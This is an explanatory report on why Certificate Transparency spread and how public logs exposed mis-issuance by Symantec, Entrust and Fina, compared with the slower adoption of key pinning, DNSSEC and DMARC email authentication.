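Stark and colleagues measured the effects mainly through usage statistics from Chrome. In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of HTTPS connections already met Chrome's CT policy, although Chrome could have penalised only 15% of connections for not meeting it. In the week ending 2 September, after the general rule took effect, Chrome required 42.6% of connections to comply, and 99.5% of those did.

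About one in 200 covered connections therefore failed, which was roughly 0.2% of all HTTPS connections. Users would not have noticed many of these failures, because a page can open dozens of connections and some only load an advertisement or a tracking image. But the rule caused more trouble than the earlier stages. CT problems accounted for 3.4% of the certificate errors that stopped a page from loading, up from 0.02% in February. The ten sites causing the most CT errors, eight of them government sites, had no SCTs at all, which suggests that their CAs had ignored the requirement.

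People often ignored the warnings. In the week ending 2 July 2018, users clicked through 47.8% of CT errors, compared with 28.0% of all certificate errors that Chrome let them bypass. The figures for early September were similar, at 49.0% and 28.2%. The reason is unclear, but the affected sites were often banks or government services, which people may have been less willing to give up on. About half the victims of an attack like the one in Iran might therefore have clicked through a CT warning, except on sites that used HSTS, where Chrome doesn't let users bypass the warning.

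Stark and colleagues also read 75 discussions of CT errors on Chrome's help forum. Many dated from autumn 2016, when a bug made outdated copies of Chrome wrongly reject sites. In 60% of the discussions, people suggested or tried the wrong remedy, such as turning off their antivirus software. In 19%, people mentioned that the site worked in another browser. One person wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like." The posters were a small, self-selected group, so we can't infer from these percentages how common such reactions were among all Chrome users.

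### Few parties had to act

Stark and colleagues attribute the low rate of breakage partly to how few organisations had to change anything. Once a CA started adding SCTs, all its customers complied when they next got a certificate. By contrast, each site's owner had to configure key pinning, a rival protection against false certificates. Amann, Gasser and colleagues (2017) scanned 193 million domains for *Mission Accomplished* and found CT on 7 million of them. They found that few sites used pinning, and those that did often misconfigured it.

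A scan from January 2018, before the general rule, shows how concentrated adoption was. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 73.0% had working HTTPS, and 54.0% of those met Chrome's CT policy. Stark and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why the compliant sites had adopted it:

| Possible reason for adoption | Share of compliant top-10,000 sites |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare obtained the certificate | 42.4% |
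| Symantec issued the certificate | 26.8% |
| The site had an extended-validation certificate | 13.4% |
| GlobalSign issued the certificate | 10.3% |

The categories overlap, and they show only what might have led a site to comply. Still, Cloudflare's share is striking because it logged its sites' certificates even though no browser required SCTs for most of those sites. Chrome's penalties can explain the Symantec and extended-validation certificates, and GlobalSign had started adding SCTs to all its certificates in autumn 2017 to prepare for the general rule.

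Stark and colleagues also credit staged enforcement. Each stage exposed mistakes while they could affect only a limited group. If Chrome had applied the rule to every CA in 2016, Symantec's faulty option might have been one of many problems appearing at once. A low error rate among one group's certificates was also evidence that Chrome could more safely extend the rule to the next group.

They also point to Chrome's freedom to decide how strictly to treat a faulty log. In February 2017, an outage led a log run by the company Venafi to publish two inconsistent versions of its tree. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the inconsistency. Chrome stopped accepting new SCTs from the log but kept accepting certificates that had enough SCTs from other logs. The decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates, and CT caused only 0.05% of Chrome's certificate errors shortly afterwards.

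Some logs were harder to do without. If Chrome had disqualified both Google's Pilot log and a Symantec log in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have had certificates that no longer complied.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody can rerun CT's introduction without the stages to test them. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, so they were largely assessing their own employers' project with data that outsiders can't check. Amann and colleagues provide some independent support for the finding that CT had gained momentum. Stark and colleagues also openly reported results unfavourable to Chrome, such as the click-through rates. They doubted that CT would have spread so widely without the backing of large organisations like Google and Cloudflare.

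### The risk of going first

A browser that introduces a strict rule before its competitors risks losing users, because a site that breaks in one browser still works in the others. Suppose a browser has a billion users, a new rule breaks a site that 1% of them need, and one in twenty of those people switches to a competitor. The browser loses 500,000 users, who are now less safe because the competitor accepts certificates that aren't in any log. If all browsers adopted the rule on the same day, nobody would gain by switching, but each browser maker would have to trust the others to keep to the date.

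Staged enforcement reduces this first-mover risk. If the first stage covers a tenth of the affected sites, the loss in the example falls to about 50,000 users, and the browser maker can stop if the loss is worse than expected. Google also had more to gain than most from going first, because the attackers in Iran had impersonated its websites. Its browser was popular enough that CAs needed it to accept their certificates. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) concludes that Chrome's market share made CT effectively compulsory for all website certificates.

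Apple followed within months. It had already required SCTs for extended-validation certificates in iOS 11 and macOS 10.13, according to *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* (Basile, 2019). In *Apple Program Updates*, Spann and Basile (2018) told CAs that Apple would require at least two SCTs for all certificates issued after 15 October 2018.

Firefox did not require Certificate Transparency until February 2025. Its developers had an experimental version in 2018, but it slowed the browser down, and they had kept it switched off for more than a year. Some also doubted that the security benefit justified the work. Mozilla eventually introduced the requirement in stages too. Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency* records that it turned on enforcement in the test version, Nightly, with release 133, in the beta with 134 and for all desktop users with 135.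 Android users got it with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

When desktop Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency in 2025, the change could break few sites. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told site owners that if their site worked in Chrome and Safari, it should work in Firefox. Firefox users had already benefited from Chrome's rule for years, because CAs that logged certificates to satisfy Chrome made their mistakes public. Until 2025, though, an attacker with an unlogged certificate could still have used it against Firefox users.

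Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google and checks the signatures on SCTs without requesting inclusion proofs. Keeler largely agreed with an earlier critic that CT is complicated for the "relatively weak security properties" it provides in practice, but still considered it useful.

SCT signatures may soon become a burden. A signature can take just 64 bytes today, but one type designed to resist quantum computers takes 2,420, so two SCTs using it would add nearly five kilobytes to a connection. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes certificates built around an inclusion proof made of 32-byte hashes. A browser that already had a recent tree head could then check that the certificate was in the log instead of relying on a promise to add it.

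## Do public certificate logs catch the mistakes they were built for?

Public logs accept false certificates as well as genuine ones, so they protect people only if someone reads an entry, realises that it is wrong and gets the certificate blocked. The CA also needs a reason to be more careful. Symantec and Entrust both lost the trust of the main browsers after outsiders examined their certificates. But 12 unauthorised certificates for a Cloudflare address went unnoticed in 2024 and 2025, the oldest for more than 18 months.

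### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, a CA that Symantec ran under the Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. The precertificate was for an extended-validation certificate, the only kind Chrome then required CAs to log. Symantec had created it during internal testing, and it was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think users had been at risk.

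Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi writes that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the practice went back to 2009. Symantec dismissed three employees, and Google required it to log all new certificates from June 2016.

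Andrew Ayer, a researcher with no connection to the affected domains, made the next discovery by searching the logs for certificates containing the words "test" or "example". He published the results on 19 January 2017. *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the affair, says Ayer identified roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that it allowed to issue certificates on its behalf.

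Google spent the next two months questioning Symantec and concluded that the problem covered at least 30,000 certificates. Mozilla counts only 127 confirmed cases. The rest were in doubt because they came from CrossCert and three similar partners, whose checks nobody could now rely on. The logs couldn't have revealed this, because a certificate looks the same whether or not anyone checked the applicant first. Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its partners, but CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017.

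Symantec was too big for browsers to stop trusting its certificates all at once. It had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015, and Google worried that people who saw too many errors would learn to ignore warnings. If only one browser acted, users would also tend to blame the browser. Google therefore proposed in March 2017 to gradually lower the maximum age of the Symantec certificates it accepted, from 33 months to nine. Some developers replied that they couldn't work out when their sites would break. Others objected that site owners who had done nothing wrong would suffer for Symantec's failures.

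Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a simpler timetable. From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec was first required to log its certificates. From October 2018, it would reject all other certificates from Symantec's old systems. Firefox planned to follow within weeks of each step. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor. The full penalty took effect 21 months after Ayer's post, but it ended Symantec's business as a CA.

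### Entrust's missing link

Entrust's downfall began with a much smaller mistake. Ryan Dickson, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out more than ten extended-validation certificates that lacked a required link to the CA's own rules, according to the company's incident report, *Entrust* (Van Brouwershaven, 2024). Every extended-validation certificate that Entrust had issued since a change in industry requirements had the same fault. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the total at about 26,668.

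Entrust argued that the missing link had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would inconvenience its customers. At first it kept issuing faulty certificates and did not start revoking the old ones. The rules required it to revoke them within five days, but by 1 May 2024 it had revoked only 55%. Mozilla judged that the original errors were fairly minor and that Entrust's response had made them much worse.

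On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. In Entrust's reply, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) expressed disappointment but also wrote, "We understand what led us here." Apple and Mozilla chose cut-off dates in November 2024, within three weeks of Chrome's. In January 2025, Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo, another CA. It presented the sale as a way to concentrate on other products, although certificates that cause warnings in Chrome are also hard to sell.

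The logs made this penalty easier on website owners than Symantec's had been. Chrome rejected an Entrust certificate only if its SCTs were dated after 11 November 2024, so certificates already in use kept working until they expired. Entrust could have backdated its certificates, but not the SCTs, because the logs sign those.

CAs often make mistakes. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents between 1 January and 20 May 2024, involving several large CAs that browsers still trust. Anyone can write a program to check for a missing link in a certificate, and the CA can't dispute the result. But a certificate issued to the wrong person can have no technical errors, and often only the owner of the domain name can tell that it was issued by mistake.

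### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Some devices connect to it over an encrypted link and check its certificate as a browser would. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

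Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within an hour and four more after some weeks, but never told Cloudflare. The other three were still unrevoked in September 2025, one of them after more than three months.

A search like Ayer's would have found the certificates, because their other names included test1.hr and testssl.finatest.hr, and at least one named its owner as "TEST D.D." Cloudflare was also unusually well placed to notice them, since it runs logs and sells a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. But that service didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains, because it received too many to review by hand and couldn't filter them adequately.

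The volume of alerts is a problem for any large organisation. A company with 10,000 certificates that renews each one every 60 days will get about 167 alerts a day, or 61,000 a year, and perhaps one of those will matter. No employee will read them all carefully. Software can discard alerts for certificates the company requested itself, but this requires a complete record of its requests.

Outsiders eventually noticed the certificates, and one posted about them on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, the security team saw a message on a public mailing list and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft was blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

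Microsoft's root store and an EU trust service trusted Fina, but the root stores of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. An attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Cloudflare found no sign of such an attack. Fina said it had kept the keys to itself and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

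Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most DNS programs don't require SCTs. Fina's certificates would have worked just as well in those programs if it had left them out of the logs. Fina also had less to lose than Symantec or Entrust, since Chrome couldn't threaten to remove a CA it had never trusted. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina unit responsible, but even a CA that small can impersonate any site to devices that trust it.

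Other CAs are, like Fina, outside Chrome's control. In 2018, Li, Lin and colleagues compared the root stores of Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple with the lists of CAs that public logs accepted. They found five trusted root CAs, out of 386, that no active log accepted. Chrome would have rejected these CAs' certificates for lack of SCTs, but browsers that didn't check for SCTs would have accepted them even though no public log had recorded them.

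### How much do monitors miss?

Few site owners could read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Most owners who want to watch for false certificates therefore rely on a monitoring service.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services. On 27 October 2018 they asked each one for all the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. They combined the answers into a list of 382,051 certificates and checked how many each service had left out:

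| Service | Share of certificates missing | Sites with certificates missing |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

These figures would understate the problem if some certificates were missing from all five services, but they may also overstate it considerably. Kimura (2023) started an online discussion, *Reliability of Monitors*, by asking about the findings. Ayer, who founded SSLMate, replied that the researchers had misused its service, reading only the first page of long results and counting certificates that no browser would accept. He said they couldn't name one valid, properly logged certificate that SSLMate had missed.

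Ayer was defending his own product, and he acknowledged that the published paper included some of his corrections. Still, the table partly supports him. The roughly 180,000 certificates it lists as missing from SSLMate belonged to only 164 sites, an average of about 1,100 each. We would expect that pattern if the researchers had trouble retrieving very long lists, which wouldn't affect sites with only a few certificates.

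A smaller test by Li and colleagues is harder to dispute, because they knew which certificates the services should return. They obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and looked for them in all five services. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 of them weeks later.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues compared six services and found 14 potential flaws. Entrust's search tool, for example, treated capital and small letters as different. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as the ordinary name, and a search for "www.facebook.com" wouldn't have found it. The main trial ran in early 2020, so the services may have improved since. Speed seems to be less of a problem. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that Censys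 typically picked up new certificates within the time logs have to publish them.

Sun and colleagues point out that other parties check CAs and logs, but nobody routinely checks monitors. They propose "watchers" that would send the same query to several monitors and investigate any differences. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) had earlier described a way for site owners to verify that a monitor's notifications were correct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes receipts for cases where an owner finds a false certificate that a paid monitor didn't report. The receipts would help show whether the monitor was at fault. For now, an owner can compare two monitors or, as one participant in Kimura's discussion suggested, sign a contract that promises complete results.

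### Who runs the logs?

Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and several commercial CAs run public logs, largely at their own expense. CAs have an incentive to do so because they can't sell certificates that browsers reject, and Google has one because it wants to protect its users. But the system depends heavily on a few companies. In October 2018, Google ran 16 of the 50 active logs that Li and colleagues identified, and Google's logs received about 65% of new records.

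Logs often fail or close. Of the 88 logs on Li and colleagues' full list, 40 were running normally, 19 had shut down and 13 had errors. Chrome's list had 32 logs, six of which Google had disqualified. Users rarely notice a closure, but every monitor has to keep up with the changes.

Publishing certificates also reveals the names inside them. Competitors can find a company's certificate for `new-product.example.org` in the logs before the launch, and attackers can search the logs for forgotten test servers. The company can't have an entry removed, because the logs are designed to prevent deletion. It can keep individual names out of the logs by getting a wildcard certificate for `*.example.org` instead. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that researchers can't find every name through the logs because of wildcard certificates. However, if the company uses one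 wildcard certificate on many servers, a thief who steals the key from the weakest server can impersonate all of them.

Checks on whether a log shows everyone the same contents are weaker than the logs' designers intended. For privacy reasons, most browsers don't ask logs for inclusion proofs, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems. Chrome has a separate auditor that verifies proofs on behalf of browsers, according to Sun and colleagues. Independent checking has depended on a few enthusiasts. Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, reported that Ayer had also built a tool for comparing what different people saw in the logs.

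### Cheaper logs and new certificates

Log operators, including Let's Encrypt, have been moving to a cheaper design. In the original design, a server looks up entries and calculates proofs for each request. A tile-based log instead stores its Merkle tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes. Anyone who wants a proof downloads the tiles and calculates it themselves. Four levels of tiles can cover 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, certificates, so the tiles for a proof take up about 32 kilobytes. Because a full tile never changes, the operator can keep it in cheap storage and let others distribute copies. The log also adds a certificate to its tree before it returns an SCT, so the SCT is no longer a promise to add the certificate later.

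Tiles will be easier for monitors to download, but monitors will still have to process every record. Sun and colleagues put the volume at 15 million new records a day in 2022. At the average size Li and colleagues measured, that is almost 90 gigabytes a day. Let's Encrypt's move from 90-day to 45-day certificates will roughly double the number of certificates it issues for the same websites.

The IETF's draft for Merkle Tree Certificates would reduce the duplication caused by sending each certificate to several logs. Each CA would instead keep its own log of everything it issues and sign the log's tree as a whole. Outside organisations would check that the CA only adds entries, and would sign the tree too. A certificate would not work without proof that it is in the log, so a CA could no longer issue it first and log it later.

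That would close a gap for any program that accepted only the new certificates, including the DNS programs that don't require SCTs today. But a CA could still add a certificate for somebody else's IP address to its own tree, and a monitor that ignored IP addresses would still miss it.

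## Why did other internet security standards stall?

HTTPS and Certificate Transparency both had automation, large intermediaries and browser makers behind them, but any one of these might have been irrelevant to their spread. Comparing them with security standards that had some of the same advantages and did much worse can help show which ones mattered. Chrome abandoned key pinning. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names, covers a small minority of domains after twenty years. Email authentication spread slowly for most of a decade, then faster once Google and Yahoo required it.

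### Key pinning

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), introduced in 2015, let a site defend itself against false certificates without a CA's help. The server sent the browser a list of key fingerprints and the length of time to remember them. At least one fingerprint had to be for a backup key, which the owner kept offline. During that time, the browser refused any certificate whose chain of signatures contained none of the listed keys. A browser that had pinned Google's keys would have rejected DigiNotar's false certificate.

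Very few sites used HPKP. Felt and colleagues found it on 0.5% of the Alexa Million in February 2017, or about 4,800 sites. That figure may be far too high. Petrov, Peskov and colleagues counted only 598 sites later that year in *Measuring the Rapid Growth of HSTS and HPKP Deployments*, and a scan from August 2016 had found 375. The two 2017 scans found HSTS on similar shares of sites, 3% and 4%, so the gap between their HPKP counts is unlikely to come from one scan reaching many more sites than the other.

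The main trouble with pinning was that a site couldn't recover quickly from a mistake. Suppose a shop pins two keys for 60 days and then loses both. It can get a new certificate within minutes, but returning customers' browsers will refuse it for up to 60 days. The shop can't send those browsers a corrected list, because they break off the connection before reading it. Of the sites that Petrov and colleagues found using HPKP, 13% hadn't listed the required number of keys.

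An owner could pin a CA's key instead, but a list of pinned keys that worked in one browser could fail in another. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, the proposal to drop pinning from Chrome, explained that root stores differ between browsers and that CAs rearrange their chains of signatures without consulting site owners. Pinning also endangered sites that had never adopted it. An attacker with a false certificate could pin the attacker's own keys in visitors' browsers, which would keep those visitors out of the real site after the attack ended, though Palmer knew of no case where this had happened.

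Some developers thought Chrome was giving up too early. One replied to Palmer that a standard like this needs 10 or 15 years, and that CT couldn't replace pinning for small sites because nobody would be watching the logs for them. Pinning was growing quickly, from 34 of the million most popular sites in October 2015 to 588 in May 2017. But HSTS, which also works by sending browsers an instruction to remember, was on 41,235. HSTS was three years older, which explains some of the difference. Recovering from a mistake was also much easier with HSTS, since any valid certificate would get the site working again. Phillip Hallam-Baker, another participant in the discussion, wasn't surprised by the low uptake, because most site owners worry far more about going offline than about confidentiality.

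Chrome 72 removed HPKP in early 2019. Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* cited its low adoption and the risks of lockout and hostile pinning.

Each site owner had to set up pinning separately and risk locking visitors out to protect them from a rare attack. Hosting companies did little to help. Cloudflare hosted the most sites with pins in Petrov and colleagues' data, with 17. Browser makers couldn't sensibly have penalised sites without pins, because careless owners would have responded by pinning badly.

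### Signed names

When someone visits example.org, a server called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address in the DNS. An attacker who feeds the resolver a false answer can send the visitor elsewhere. DNSSEC prevents this with signatures. The operator of example.org signs its DNS records, and the registry that runs .org publishes and signs a fingerprint of the operator's key. The root of the DNS does the same for .org's key. A resolver that checks DNSSEC follows this chain and rejects an answer whose signature is wrong.

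APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts DNSSEC validation at 36% in 2025 and secure delegation at 7%. CircleID explains that the first figure mostly reflects which resolvers internet providers choose for their customers, while the second measures the share of domains that operators have signed. The signed share is somewhat higher when measured by queries. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 in September 2026 were for signed domains.

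Resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures reject a domain with a broken signature but accept one with no signatures. An owner who adopts DNSSEC and breaks a signature by mistake therefore becomes unreachable for about a third of users, while an owner who ignores DNSSEC suffers no penalty. HTTPS had the same perverse incentive until browsers began labelling plain HTTP sites as not secure.

DNSSEC mistakes are common enough to worry about. Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* cites 2025 research in which failed key checks and expired signatures caused over 70% of DNSSEC failures, and 18% of the affected domains stayed broken long afterwards. A cautious rollout doesn't always expose the problem in time. Slack's engineers had successfully enabled DNSSEC on all the company's other public domains before their attempt on slack.com went wrong.

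DNSSEC also benefits a website less than it used to. If a false DNS answer sends a visitor to an attacker's server, the browser will normally reject the HTTPS connection because the attacker has no valid certificate for the site. DNSSEC still helps in other cases, such as when a CA relies on the DNS to check who controls a domain name.

Setting up DNSSEC often takes manual work, as getting a certificate did before Let's Encrypt. The owner often has to copy details of the domain's cryptographic key from the company that runs its DNS to the registrar that sold the name, and may have to repeat this whenever the key changes. APNIC describes an automatic alternative, in which the domain's operator publishes the new key's details in the domain's own records, signed with the old key, and the registry picks them up. Registries for several countries, including Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic,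 already do this.

Generic domains such as .com need approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, to use this automation. There are 159.4 million .com domains, 42% of the world's total. The IETF has published guidelines intended to make approval easier. They recommend that a registry refuse any update that would break the domain, and that resolvers keep a changed record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that the owner can undo a mistake quickly, which pinning did not allow.

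Low adoption isn't inevitable, though. APNIC Labs reported in 2023 that about 60% of .nl domains used DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% of .com domains, and credited incentives, including financial ones. The technology was the same, so technical difficulty can't fully explain .com's figure. But .nl is a much smaller market, and the registries differ in other ways, so the financial incentives may not account for the whole gap.

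Google could have offered a different incentive by ranking sites that used DNSSEC higher in search results. The Internet Society asked for this when Google announced its HTTPS ranking signal in August 2014, but Google doesn't appear to have ever announced a signal for DNSSEC. Given how little HTTPS affected rankings, a DNSSEC signal might not have mattered much, except perhaps by giving hosting companies something to advertise.

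### Email before and after 2024

Email's original design included no check on the sender's address, so a fraudster can send an invoice that appears to come from billing@florist.example. Three standards now work together to prevent this. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the florist publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message. A message can pass either check for some other domain while displaying the florist's address, so Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires the displayed address to match a domain that passed. In its DMARC record, the florist also asks receiving servers to take no special action on messages that fail ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

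Gmail first required some form of authentication in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. The same announcement required bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, to set up SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record from February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

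*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) compiles earlier scans of the million most popular domains and adds its own from May 2023. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin) gives figures for July 2026.

| Scan of the top million domains | SPF | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| May 2023 | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| July 2026 | about 62% | about 46% |

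SPF adoption barely changed after the new rules, but most domains that handle email already had it. DMARC adoption doubled. It started at 5.1% in 2018 and rose by about 3.5 percentage points a year until May 2023, then by about 7 points a year. Part of the acceleration came too early for the rules to explain, since DMARC's share nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2023 scans. The timing within 2024 is stronger evidence that the rules had an effect. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* found that adoption grew more than twice as fast from February to December 2024 as in the same months of 2023. Red Sift sells DMARC services, but Berezin also sees a sudden rise in adoption.

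The rules affected mail as well as records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. If Google measured this drop the same way as the earlier 75% fall, the two together eliminated about 91% of such messages. Google was assessing its own policy in both cases, but few others could have counted the messages.

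Google enforced the rules gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists temporary error codes that identify which requirement a sender has failed, and from November 2025 Google rejected more non-compliant mail outright. A message that lacks SPF or DKIM may bounce or land in the spam folder, but the main penalty listed for a missing DMARC record is that Google won't help with delivery problems.

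### A record that asks for nothing

Google accepts a DMARC record set to "none", and many domain owners went no further. Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in July 2026. Only 46.9% of these, or about 21% of the top million domains, requested that receivers quarantine or reject every failing message. Nearly 91,000 domains used the same minimal record, which requests neither action nor reports, so fraudsters can still forge their addresses without the owners being notified.

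Unlike the minimal record, stricter settings can disrupt the delivery of legitimate email. If the florist switches to "reject" but has forgotten that an outside company sends its newsletters, receivers may refuse those newsletters. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with "none", using the reports to find such senders, and then moving to "reject". Owners are slow to take the last step. Of 19,625 popular domains that were collecting reports under a weak policy in April 2025, only 968, or 5%, had the strictest configuration by December. A hobbyist who runs a family mail server commented on Berezin's article that "quarantine" might make delivery worse, and that there wasn't time to process the reports.

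Warning owners about mistakes doesn't fix many of them either. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faulty SPF records, and two weeks later only 3.3% of the errors were gone. Some of the errors came from a hosting company's advice. Bluehost recommended an SPF record that needed 14 lookups when the standard allows 10, and 68,347 domains had included it. Relying on hosts to set up security for their customers can therefore spread one error to all of them.

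Email providers can help set up DMARC, but they usually can't complete the setup, because whoever controls the domain controls its DMARC record. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports an August 2026 scan of popular domains, which found DMARC on 58.1% overall but on 89.4% of those using Microsoft 365, after adjusting for popularity. Companies that pay for Microsoft 365 may simply be better organised, and Chenard warns against attributing the difference to the provider.

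The US government asked for more than Google did. A 2017 order from the Department of Homeland Security required civilian agencies to move to a DMARC policy of "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agencies' domains with DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. Only about 5% of the top million domains had DMARC in 2018, so a general trend can't explain much of that rise. Agencies had less choice than ordinary domain owners, and there were far fewer of them.

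Internet routing has a related safeguard, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). Networks announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a network that wrongly announces someone else's block can receive traffic meant for that block. Under RPKI, the holder of a block signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can drop announcements that contradict the record. When a large network starts dropping them, signing becomes more worthwhile. Holders who haven't signed aren't penalized, because networks normally still accept announcements of blocks that have no record. This incentive is closer to Ozment and Schechter's model, in which the benefit grows as others adopt, than to Gmail's refusal to deliver mail.

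### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares the standards on six conditions that might explain how widely each was adopted. "Safe" means that an ordinary mistake won't take the owner offline for long.

| Condition | HTTPS | CT | DMARC record | Key pinning | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can check compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few gatekeepers can penalise those who abstain | Yes | Yes | Yes, for bulk senders | No | Not at present |
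| Intermediaries can comply for their customers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Compliance is cheap and safe | Since about 2015 | Yes | Yes, for "none" | No | Only if automated |
| Enforcement can come in measured stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untried | Untried |
| Gatekeepers can find and expel cheats | Yes, CAs | Yes, CAs and logs | Partly | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Adoption | 95–99% of Chrome page loads | 99.5% of covered connections (2018) | 46% of top million domains | Under 1% of top million sites | 7% of domains |

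A machine can check compliance with all five standards, including the two that did badly, so automatic checking clearly isn't enough to make a standard succeed. It is probably necessary for any gatekeeper that handles billions of connections or messages, because nobody could judge them individually. But a simple test can be passed without improving security. With DMARC, Google could check whether a record existed, and domain owners published records that did nothing.

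Site owners who are free to refuse a security standard seem to adopt it only if doing so is both inexpensive and safe. HPKP was free, but sites that used it risked losing their visitors. DNSSEC carries a milder version of the same risk. Compulsion can overcome these obstacles in a small group, as it did with federal agencies.

Only the three more successful standards had penalties for not adopting them, but adoption can grow without penalties. HTTPS was already spreading before browsers labelled plain HTTP, and DNSSEC reached 60% of .nl domains with rewards. Still, no standard in the table became nearly universal without some penalty, although for HTTPS this was mostly a label and the loss of some features. The causation also runs partly the other way, because penalties are easier to impose once a standard is widely adopted. A resolver that refused unsigned domains today would cut its users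 off from most of the internet, so resolvers can't require DNSSEC until far more domains adopt it. CT avoided this problem because Chrome could limit its rule to new certificates, which came from a small number of CAs.

Help from intermediaries is probably necessary to reach the long tail quickly. CT, which needed almost nothing from site owners, spread the furthest. Pinning needed careful work from each of them, and DMARC falls between the two in both effort and adoption. If ICANN approves automation for .com, DNSSEC might be a good test of how much intermediaries help, since the standard itself would stay the same.

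Staged enforcement seems helpful but not necessary. It made CT less risky for Chrome, but the US government got results by setting deadlines for all its agencies at once. Expelling cheats matters only when a standard depends on trusting what someone says, as HTTPS depends on trusting what CAs say. But a spammer can honestly authenticate its own domain, so Google also limits the share of a sender's messages that users report as spam.

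These judgements rest on very few cases. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and five standards can cover at most five of them. The standards also aren't independent, since Google helped decide the outcome for at least four. And the conditions come from these same cases, so their fit is unsurprising. Country-code domains would allow a fairer test. Many registries offer the same DNSSEC standard with different prices, incentives and degrees of automation, and researchers could compare adoption before and after each registry changed one of these factors.

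## Which parts of agent security can a machine check?

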